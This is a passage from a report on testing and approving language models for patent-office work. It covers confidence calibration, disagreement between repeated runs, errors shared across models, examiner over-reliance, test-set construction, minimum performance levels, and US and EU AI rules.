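Stated confidence has two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the confidence matches how often the model is right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines a score as calibrated if answers given with confidence *p* are correct with probability *p*. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect,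 and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose two models each get 85 answers in 100 right. The first gives 85 per cent confidence for every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but an examiner can't use its confidence to find the 15 wrong answers. The second gives 99 per cent for every right answer and 95 per cent for every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, but an office could catch all 15 errors by referring every answer below 97 per cent to an examiner.

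The Brier score, a common measure that combines calibration and discrimination, would favour the wrong model here. It averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.128 and the second 0.135. An office that wants to use confidence for referral should therefore ask for the discrimination score separately. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, discrimination improved less than calibration. It improved on the customer-service tasks but not noticeably on the general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

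The most useful test of a warning sign is how the error rate among the remaining cases falls as the office refers more cases to an examiner. Suppose a model gets 150 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the office refers the least consistent cases first. In 80 of the 150, the model's answers vary between runs, and in the other 70 it gives the same wrong answer every time.

| Cases referred | Errors among the rest | Error rate among the rest |
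|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| 100 | 100 of 900 | 11% |
| 200 | 70 of 800 | 9% |
| 600 | 35 of 400 | 9% |

The curve would drop steeply over the first 200 referrals and then nearly level off. After that, only stable errors are left, and nothing distinguishes them from correct answers. Further referrals still reduce the number of errors, but only at the rate that picking files at random would.

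### How well the warning signs predict legal errors

The follow-up test by Zhang and colleagues allows the same calculation for real contract questions. They asked about each of 93 contracts 12 times, with small changes in layout. The table shows what would happen if an office accepted only unanimous answers and referred the rest to an examiner.

| | Error rate with no referral | Share referred | Error rate among the rest |
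|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19% | 17% | 14% |
| Jev (a decision model) | 25% | 10% | 20% |

Using disagreement as a warning roughly halved the error rate for two of the models. But even Claude was wrong on six of the 76 contracts where all 12 answers matched. With so few contracts, its true error rate on unanimous answers could be between about 4 and 16 per cent.

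Referring cases on which runs disagree can work much less well on hard questions. In the science test by Ding, referring every case in which fewer than 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's runs agreed would have removed 23 per cent of the cases and lowered the error rate only from 52 to 48 per cent. Althoubi cites work by Tan and colleagues on an error detector that relies on differences between answers. The detector's discrimination score was 0.88 for errors that varied between runs but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for errors that the model repeated every time.

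In another test, Ding compared GPT-4.1 mini's ratings of its own confidence with agreement between its runs on 50 science questions, 39 of which yielded a usable rating. The correlation with correctness was 0.21 for the confidence ratings and 0.31 for agreement. Both correlations were weak, and the sample was too small to show which signal is better.

Models also tend to answer when they should decline. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models passages from US court opinions and asked which of five statements described the holding of a cited case, with a sixth option for "none of these". None of the five statements was correct in 31 per cent of the 5,314 items, but six language models still picked one in 38 to 86 per cent of those items. The decision models in the test also reported probabilities, which an office could use to decide which cases to refer to an examiner. Their probability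 for "none" separated items with a correct statement from items without one, with discrimination scores of 0.73 to 0.89.

A confidence signal can also reverse its meaning when an office changes a model's settings. Althoubi found that in one model, a higher probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when extended reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. An office that turns on extended reasoning should retest its referral rule.

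### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

A second model can catch an error that the first repeats across runs, if it doesn't make the same error. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a cheap decision model from Perplexity chose the same option. This cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of items. But unnecessary reviews, where a person had to check an item even though the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. The total review workload would be higher, because these figures exclude items sent for review when none of the holdings applied.

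On these figures, the two-model check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Demir also calculated results for a wrong citation that is ten times as bad. For most pairs of models, the best policy then sent more than half of all items to a person and left wrong citations in about 2 per cent or less. No one has measured the true ratio for legal research, and a patent office would have to set its own.

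Different models share many errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong option, with average agreement of 87 per cent. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability won't come from consensus, but this experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The vote weighted weak and strong models equally and still beat the average model by ten points. A panel of the four best models might have done better. They also argue that the models collectively "know" the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. But with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be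 right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Other studies also find shared errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 both missed 14 of the science questions in Ding's study and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. In the appeals test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, however, instability was mostly specific to each model. A second model may therefore be better at exposing chance variation than shared misconceptions.

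An office that wants a second model should therefore choose one from another developer and measure how often the two models make the same error on the office's own questions. Asking the second model to review the first one's answer does not remove the risk of shared errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes a study of 160 business and finance questions in which models judging answers without a reference answer agreed with experts mainly on questions the models could have answered correctly themselves.

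### Whether the examiner catches the rest

After an office has taken a vote across the model's runs and referred the doubtful cases, it relies on examiners to find the errors in the remaining drafts. If 9 per cent of those drafts are wrong and examiners catch half of the errors, about 4.5 per cent of the decisions they sign will be wrong. The share of errors that examiners catch matters as much as the model's error rate, but much less is known about it.

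An early study of patent examination, *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal, 2020), gives some reason for optimism. It combined observational data with an experiment on a machine-learning tool for finding prior art. When the tool's input was incomplete, which can result from strategic behaviour, it tended to return documents worded like the claims, and people needed expertise in the field to find the most relevant ones. If the engineer had called her motion sensor an "inertial state detector", such a tool might have missed the torch patent, but an expert would have known to look for it. However, the study predates today's language models and concerned a search tool, and finding a document that is missing from a list is a different task from finding the flaw in a finished argument.

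In *How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?*, Zheng estimates from US patent data that combining machine predictions with examiners' expertise could increase citations to patents by up to 26 per cent. Citations are a rough sign of a patent's importance and do not show that the office was right to grant it. The estimate also does not show how examiners would react to a wrong prediction.

The more direct evidence on over-reliance comes from medicine and is less encouraging. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) summarises several experiments. Clinicians tended to follow a model's advice even when it was wrong, and biased or overconfident output made them less accurate even after training in how to use AI. In one study from 2025, clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. If patent examiners react the same way, a referral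 marked "the model could not decide" may do harm. It is probably safer to send the file without that message or any of the model's drafts.

Lawyers are open to the same influence. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number affected the sentences chosen by judges and students at least as much as precedent did. Human review can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Nielsen and colleagues mention a study of recidivism predictions in which only about 10 per cent of judges outperformed the algorithm. None of this research tested patent examiners reviewing a language model's draft, so an office would have to measure how often its own examiners catch errors, for instance with the planted errors suggested earlier.

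The hardest error for an examiner to catch is one that a model repeats in fluent prose on every run. The runs don't disagree, so they don't trigger a referral. The stated confidence is high, and a note that all five runs agreed makes the draft look safer than it is. Relevance is also a poor sign of correctness. Among the 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested, those whose written answers addressed the question most directly tended to be less correct (correlation −0.46, weak evidence with so few models). Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or did not exist.

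Better models could make it harder for examiners to keep checking drafts carefully. An examiner who finds a mistake in one draft out of five has a reason to keep looking, but if only one in fifty is wrong, careful checks usually find nothing, and a busy examiner will be tempted to skip them.

Examiners can avoid being swayed by a model's persuasive draft by writing down a provisional view before they open it. For a bicycle lamp that uses a sensor known from a torch, that might take two sentences on whether anyone would have moved the sensor to a bicycle. This takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save, so an office might require it only for the points that decide the case.

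An examiner who forms a view before reading the model's draft runs a different risk of missing errors when the draft agrees. Nielsen and colleagues describe research by Liu and Li on judges in Shenzhen who reached a decision and then had a language model write the reasons. Liu and Li warned that judges can easily overlook errors in reasons that support a decision they have already made. The examiner should therefore open every cited passage even when the draft reaches the expected conclusion. Asking the model for the best case for the opposite result may also help.

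Nielsen and colleagues recommend showing several outputs side by side so that readers can see where they differ. That should help when the model's answer changes between runs. If the model repeats the same error in every run, however, five matching drafts would only add to the examiner's false confidence, so the office could hide the vote count until the examiner has reached a conclusion.

If examiners decide only the doubtful cases afresh, the office gets no independent answers for the cases in which the model's runs all agreed. It can get some by picking unanimous cases at random and having examiners decide them without seeing the drafts. If 8 per cent of unanimous answers are wrong, as in Claude's contract results, a sample of 36 cases has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error.

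## Selecting a model and approving it for use

A patent office must decide which model to use, if any, and for which tasks. It should follow a fixed order, setting its standards before it sees the test results, because people find it hard to set fair standards once they know the results.

1. Decide which types of question the model will answer and what examiners will do with the answers.
2. Build a test set from cases decided after the model's training data ends.
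3. Have experts settle the reference answers and mark the questions that don't have one.
4. Set a minimum level for each property.
5. Run the tests.
6. Try the system on live files without letting it affect them.
7. Approve one fixed version for the tasks it passed.
8. Test again after every change.

Every candidate may fail. If so, the office can keep its current process or look for a less demanding task for the best candidate.

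### The model's task

Approval should cover named tasks only, because a model that can reliably look up how long an applicant has to reply may still be unfit to draft an obviousness rejection. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the bicycle lamp's filing deadline, a failure could be any date other than Monday 9 March, or the right date supported by the wrong rule. For obviousness, it could be a draft that relies on a document outside the prior art or ignores the applicant's main argument.

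Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. This is sensible, but a model that referred every case would never fail by this measure, so the patent office also needs a limit on referrals.

The task description should include the examiner's role. "An examiner reviews the draft" could mean that the examiner opens every cited document, or that the examiner reads the draft once before signing. A model needs to be much better in the second case.

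### Building the test set

Old cases are risky to use as test questions because a model may have learned their outcomes in training. Suppose 100 of the 300 questions in a test were in the training data with their answers. A model that gets 85 per cent of unfamiliar questions right but has memorised the other 100 answers will score 90 per cent.

Using cases decided after the training data ends solves only part of this problem, because much of a patent file becomes public before the decision. Offices normally publish an application about eighteen months after its priority date. The EPO often publishes its search report at the same time, with a code beside each document showing how damaging the examiner thought it was. Another office may also have decided a parallel application years earlier. The tester therefore has to check when the search report and any foreign decisions came out for each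 test case. If too few clean cases remain, experts can write new questions or edit decided cases as described earlier. The tester should also block the model's internet access so that it can't look up the result.

Sending questions to a supplier can leak them too. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies, gives two ways to test a model that an agency cannot inspect. The agency can query the service and observe the answers, or give the supplier test data and receive the results. A patent office should prefer to run the queries itself, since a supplier that holds the questions can tune the model to them. Its contract should also forbid the supplier to train on the questions. The memorandum recommends a similar term for agency data in general.

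To produce the reference answers, two experts should answer each question separately, using the same documents that the model will receive. If they disagree because one of them overlooked something, a third expert can settle the answer. If they disagree and neither has made a mistake, the question is open. Open questions can be used to assess the model's stability and the quality of its reasons, but not its accuracy.

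Experts need to finish this work before they see any model's answers. Some reference answers will still turn out to be wrong. Rechecking only the questions that a promising model failed can raise its score but never lower it, so the experts should also recheck a random sample of the questions it passed, without knowing which questions the model passed and which it failed.

**Sample size.** The table shows how much a test can establish when its questions are independent of one another. The margin is the 95 per cent margin of error for a model that scores 90 per cent.

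| Questions | Margin either way | What no errors of a given kind would support |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points | Below about 6% |
| 100 | 5.9 points | Below about 3% |
| 300 | 3.4 points | Below about 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | Below about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 1.1 points | Below about 0.1% |

A model with no deadline errors in the last column may still make them in later use. If its true error rate were 1 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of answering 300 questions without a deadline error.

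These numbers apply to each type of question separately, because a model can score well on average and still be weak on one type. Suppose 30 of the 300 questions concern priority dates, and a model answers 15 of those and 255 of the other 270 correctly. Its overall score is 90 per cent, but its score on priority dates is 50 per cent, which is no better than chance if the questions are yes-or-no.

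Testing six types of task with 300 questions each requires 1,800 questions. If two experts spend 20 minutes each on every question, that takes 1,200 hours, not counting the time to settle disagreements. An office that doesn't have that much expert time should test fewer types of task and approve the model only for those, instead of spreading 300 questions over all six.

### Setting minimum levels

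In April 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that the USPTO lacked specific, measurable objectives for judging whether its AI tools had succeeded (*USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight of Its Artificial Intelligence*). The auditors examined two of the six tools then in use, one for classifying applications and one for searching prior art. They recommended that the office set such objectives while planning a project. Without them, an office can pick whichever figure has improved and call the tool a success.

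The office has since adopted performance indicators for all its AI projects. Snell & Wilmer report that these include shorter waiting times, better quality, lower costs and more fee income. These are reasonable aims for an office, but only quality has much to do with whether a model's answers are right, and it needs to be defined more precisely before anyone can test it.

**Three invented models.** Suppose three models answer a large set of true-or-false questions, five times each.

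| | Always right | Mixed | Always wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78% | 20% | 2% | 92% |
| Model B | 86% | 6% | 8% | 89% |
| Model C | 83% | 2% | 15% | 84% |

C is the most stable of the three but the least accurate. All three would comfortably pass the 0.8 threshold for mode agreement that Khera and colleagues suggested.

One way to choose a model is to combine accuracy and stability into a weighted score. A model's stability is the share of questions it gives the same answer to on all five runs, which is 80 per cent for A, 94 for B and 98 for C.

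| Weight on accuracy | Weight on stability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | **92.0** | 89.0 | 84.0 |
| 75% | 25% | 89.0 | **90.3** | 87.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 86.0 | **91.5** | 91.0 |
| 25% | 75% | 83.0 | 92.8 | **94.5** |

Each model ranks first under some choice of weights, and patent law does not determine which weights are right. With equal weights, model A ranks last by a wide margin.

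The comparison changes if the office refers every question with mixed answers to an examiner. A then leaves 2 errors among 80 unreferred questions (2.5 per cent), B leaves 8 among 94 (8.5 per cent), and C leaves 15 among 98 (15.3 per cent). However, the office must refer ten times as many questions with A as with C.

Suppose the office had decided in advance to allow errors in at most 5 per cent of unreferred answers and referral of at most 25 per cent of questions. Only model A would meet both limits. If the office had only enough examiners to handle referral of 10 per cent of questions, none of the three models would pass, and the office would need more examiners or a better model. A weighted score would still have ranked one of the three first, even though none was acceptable.

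The main reason to prefer minimum levels is that in a weighted score, a strength can make up for a weakness that the office can't accept. Rabanser and colleagues average several properties into one reliability score, but they treat safety as a separate, hard constraint. They do so because an agent that behaved safely 99 per cent of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent could still have an excellent average.

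Minimum levels also have drawbacks. If the limit is 5 per cent, a model that makes errors in 5.1 per cent of answers fails and one at 4.9 per cent passes, although no test of practical size can tell them apart. In a test of 300 questions, A would have 6 errors among 240 unreferred answers, so its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1 to a little over 5 per cent. To be confident that A met the limit, an office would need a larger test. With 600 questions and the same rates of error and referral, the top of the range would be a bit over 4 per cent.

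**The cost of referrals.** If several models pass, the office can choose between them on cost. Suppose an examiner needs 30 minutes to decide a question from scratch and 10 minutes to check a draft. Examiners catch half the errors in drafts, and they get 5 per cent of the questions they decide themselves wrong. For 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| | Questions referred | Errors in unreferred drafts | Errors left after review | Examiner hours |
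|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | – | 50 | 500 |
| Model A | 200 | 20 | 20 | 233 |
| Model B | 60 | 80 | 43 | 187 |
| Model C | 20 | 150 | 76 | 173 |

Model A takes 60 hours more than C and leaves 56 fewer wrong answers. C saves the most time but leaves more errors than examiners would make without a model. The 5 per cent error rate for examiners on referred questions probably understates A's errors, because the questions A refers are likely to be harder than average. If examiners got 15 per cent of referred questions wrong, A would leave 40 errors, still fewer than B's 49.

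A model must be more accurate if examiners review its drafts less thoroughly. The share of unreferred decisions that are wrong after review equals the error rate in the drafts multiplied by the share of errors that examiners miss. If the office will accept one wrong decision in 100, the error rate in the drafts can be at most 5 per cent when examiners catch four in five errors, 2 per cent when they catch half, and 1 per cent when they sign without reading. Model A meets this standard only if examiners catch at least 60 per cent of its errors. The minimum is 88 per cent for Model B and 93 per cent for Model C.

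Lighter review also requires a larger test, because a test of 300 questions can't show that an error rate is much below 1 per cent. An office that wants to relax its review because the drafts have looked good for a year should first repeat the approval with stricter levels and more questions.

Suppliers who know that an office measures stability can easily raise the score without making their models more accurate. Suppose A's supplier sets the temperature to zero, and the model settles on the right answer for 14 of every 20 mixed questions and the wrong answer for the other 6. It is now always right on 92 per cent of all questions and always wrong on 8 per cent. Accuracy is unchanged, stability is perfect, and nothing needs referral. But the error rate among unreferred answers has risen from 2.5 to 8 per cent, because the model now consistently repeats the six errors that disagreement between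 its answers used to expose. A limit on stable errors would catch this problem, which a minimum stability score alone would reward.

### Comparing candidates on the same questions

A paired comparison of two models on the same questions uses only the questions that exactly one of them got right. Questions that both got right, or both got wrong, don't help to show which model is better.

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 300 questions once, and A gets 276 right and B gets 267. How strongly this suggests that A is better depends on how many questions both models got wrong. If each had answered a different set of 300, the gap of 3 percentage points would have a margin of error of 4.7 points and would be weak evidence that A is better.

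| | Only A right | Only B right | How often chance would give a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of A's errors are also B's | 10 | 1 | 1% |
| Most are | 15 | 6 | 8% |
| The two models' errors are unrelated | 30 | 21 | 26% |

The final column is calculated as if the models were equally good and each of these questions were equally likely to favour either one. The gap is nine questions in every row, but only the top row is good evidence that A is better. Miller, whose formula for margins of error appears earlier, also recommends analysing the differences question by question. An office needs each model's individual answers to do this, so a supplier's summary score won't be enough.

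Picking the best of many versions by their scores on one test tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. Suppose an office writes ten prompts, each of which would get 90 per cent of questions right in the long run, and keeps whichever scores highest on 300 questions. If the scores vary independently, the winner will average nearly 93 per cent, and the extra points will be due to luck. Testing every prompt on the same questions would make the effect smaller but would not remove it. The office should develop its prompts on one set of questions and keep another set unopened for the final test.

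### Trying the system without effect

Live files are more likely than test files to contain poor scans, missing pages and recently amended claims, and a service that answers quickly in a test may slow down when hundreds of examiners use it. The next step is therefore a trial on live files in which examiners decide as usual and never see the model's answers.

The tester then compares the model's conclusions with the examiner's. When they disagree, the error may be the examiner's, so a panel of experts should judge the disputed files without knowing which conclusion came from the model. The panel should also judge some files on which the model and examiner agreed, since both may be wrong.

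Examiners don't see the drafts in this trial, so the office needs the test with planted errors described earlier to learn how they would react. The minimum levels depend on the share of errors that examiners catch. If the office initially guessed that share, it should use the test to check the guess before approving a model.

The USPTO's plans cover part of this step. Snell & Wilmer report that the office intended to run its pilots in isolated environments, with examiners designing them, and that examiners would be able to edit all the output.

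American policy is less strict for pilots than for regular use. Vought's memorandum exempts a pilot from the minimum practices described below if it is limited in scale and duration and certified by the agency's chief AI officer. Where possible, people who interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. A trial whose output doesn't affect applications easily meets these conditions. A pilot that drafted real office actions would be more troubling, because the results would affect applicants who might not know they were part of an experiment.

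### Approving one version and retesting it

Approval should cover one exact configuration: the model version and its settings, the prompt, the legal texts the model can search, and the rule for referring cases. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence supports only the configuration that produced it. If anyone changes the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow, the office should document the change and retest whatever it affects.

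A security approval does not establish that a model gives correct legal answers. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that the USPTO relied on its "authority to operate" process to assess the risks of AI, although that process concentrates on cybersecurity and privacy. A system could pass it and still give the wrong filing deadline. The Department of Commerce, to which the USPTO belongs, also requires its chief information officer to approve every AI system before use. According to *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Epley, 2025), that officer can withdraw the approval of a system that breaks department policy.

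A supplier can change a model without notice, even if the patent office keeps its own configuration fixed. Suppose an update corrects 12 of model A's answers on the 300 test questions but makes 12 others wrong. Overall accuracy stays at 92 per cent, so a monthly report of the average would not reveal the change. But examiners who had learned to distrust the model on priority dates might now be checking those answers needlessly, while missing new errors on reply periods because they had stopped checking them.

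To detect an update to the model, the office can keep a set of questions that the approved version answered identically over many runs, and ask them again every day. As with repeated runs, 59 questions will very probably reveal an update that changes 5 per cent of answers, but 299 are needed for one that changes 1 per cent. A single changed answer may be due to chance, so the office should first repeat that question several times. If the change persists, the office should stop using the model for that task until it has run the full test again.

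Vought's memorandum requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI systems for changes after deployment and to plan reassessments after significant modifications, including updates that would make earlier evaluations misleading.

Each retest also makes the test less useful, because prompt writers learn which questions the last version failed and adjust the prompts to them, and because the questions pass through the supplier's computers again. An office should therefore replace part of the set every year with newly decided cases, while keeping enough old questions for a paired comparison between versions.

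### Official rules on AI

**United States.** Vought's memorandum applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, access to government programs and services, and strategic assets such as high-value property. A use that meets this definition is still high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

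A ranked list of possible prior art probably isn't a principal basis for a rejection, since the examiner still has to read the documents and make the argument. A complete draft that an examiner signs after a few minutes is much closer to being one. It is less clear whether refusing a patent affects one of the listed interests. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for a decision. Patent examination is not one of them, though the list includes rulings on requests for "critical federal services, processes, and benefits".

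Before using high-impact AI, an agency must write an impact assessment and test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and invite feedback. None of these practices includes a minimum accuracy or requires a model to give the same answer to a repeated question, though the memorandum lists "unreliable" outputs among the sources of risk.

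Federal agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* mentions that the USPTO's entries include a tool that helps examiners find relevant documents. But there is no sign that the office has classified any examination tool as high-impact.

- In the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, the Department of Commerce reported 57 uses and marked none as affecting rights or safety, the categories that came before "high-impact".
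- AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reorganises the government's data for 2025, shows twelve agencies with high-impact uses, and Commerce is not among them. The twelve account for 443 of the 445 such uses, so this is strong evidence but not quite proof.

The U.S. Department of Commerce now publishes its entries in its *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*, which took that name after an executive order of September 2026. Readers can check there how the USPTO classifies a new drafting tool. In September 2025, Epley wrote that the department was still considering its own criteria for high-impact AI.

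Critics think the "principal basis" test exempts too many AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 uses that agencies had marked as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer classed as high-impact in 2025. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. A tool that drafts rejections would clearly qualify under that test. The counterargument is that a search engine would qualify too, and an agency that had to write an impact assessment for every minor tool might take less care over the important ones.

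The "high-impact" label may matter less than it seems. Agencies had until April 2026 to follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. When an entry is missing, people outside the agency can't tell whether it ran the test.

The USPTO is reviewing its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), according to its *AI Strategy* page. In that strategy, the office promised to judge whether it could deploy new AI "without posing undue risk", but a tester would need a numerical threshold to apply that standard.

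**European Union.** Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement of consistency. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must "perform consistently in those respects" throughout their life. The supplier must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured, but the article sets no figure. Its wording also seems to concern steady performance over time more than giving the same answer when a question is repeated. A supplier could argue that the erratic model described earlier is consistent because it would be right 85 per cent of the time every month.

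The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention patent examination. The closest entry covers AI that helps a judicial authority to research facts and law and apply the law to a case. That would include a court hearing a patent dispute, but probably not examiners in a national patent office, who are administrative officials. It is doubtful that the Act binds the EPO at all, because the EPO is an international organisation with its own treaty and not an EU body. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so the timing needs checking.

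A patent office not covered by the Act could still borrow from Article 15 by requiring suppliers to declare their models' accuracy and how they measured it. Ideally, it would also ask for the share of stable errors.

The EPO describes its approach to AI as human-centric, with examiners remaining responsible for decisions. This fits the signature rule discussed earlier. This approach establishes who decides, but an office could follow it with any of the three invented models, including C.

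The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework lists reliability among the characteristics of a trustworthy system and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. Pan and colleagues describe a 2026 NIST draft called TEVV-Athlon, which divides evaluation into four stages: stating the objectives, building an evaluation for the context, taking the measurements, and questioning the resulting evidence. An office that follows the eight steps above would carry out all four stages.

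| | Does it cover patent examination? | Does it mention consistency? | Does it set a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum on high-impact AI | Only if the AI is a principal basis for a decision with a listed effect | Lists unreliable output as a risk, but requires no repeat test | No minimum accuracy or stability |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Probably not | Yes, over the system's life | No, but the supplier must declare its accuracy |
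| NIST risk framework | Yes, for any office that adopts it | As part of reliability | No |

Some industries set numerical limits on errors. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A patent office doesn't need a limit that strict, but it could publish its own limits before it tests a model, so that applicants and their attorneys can hold the office to them.
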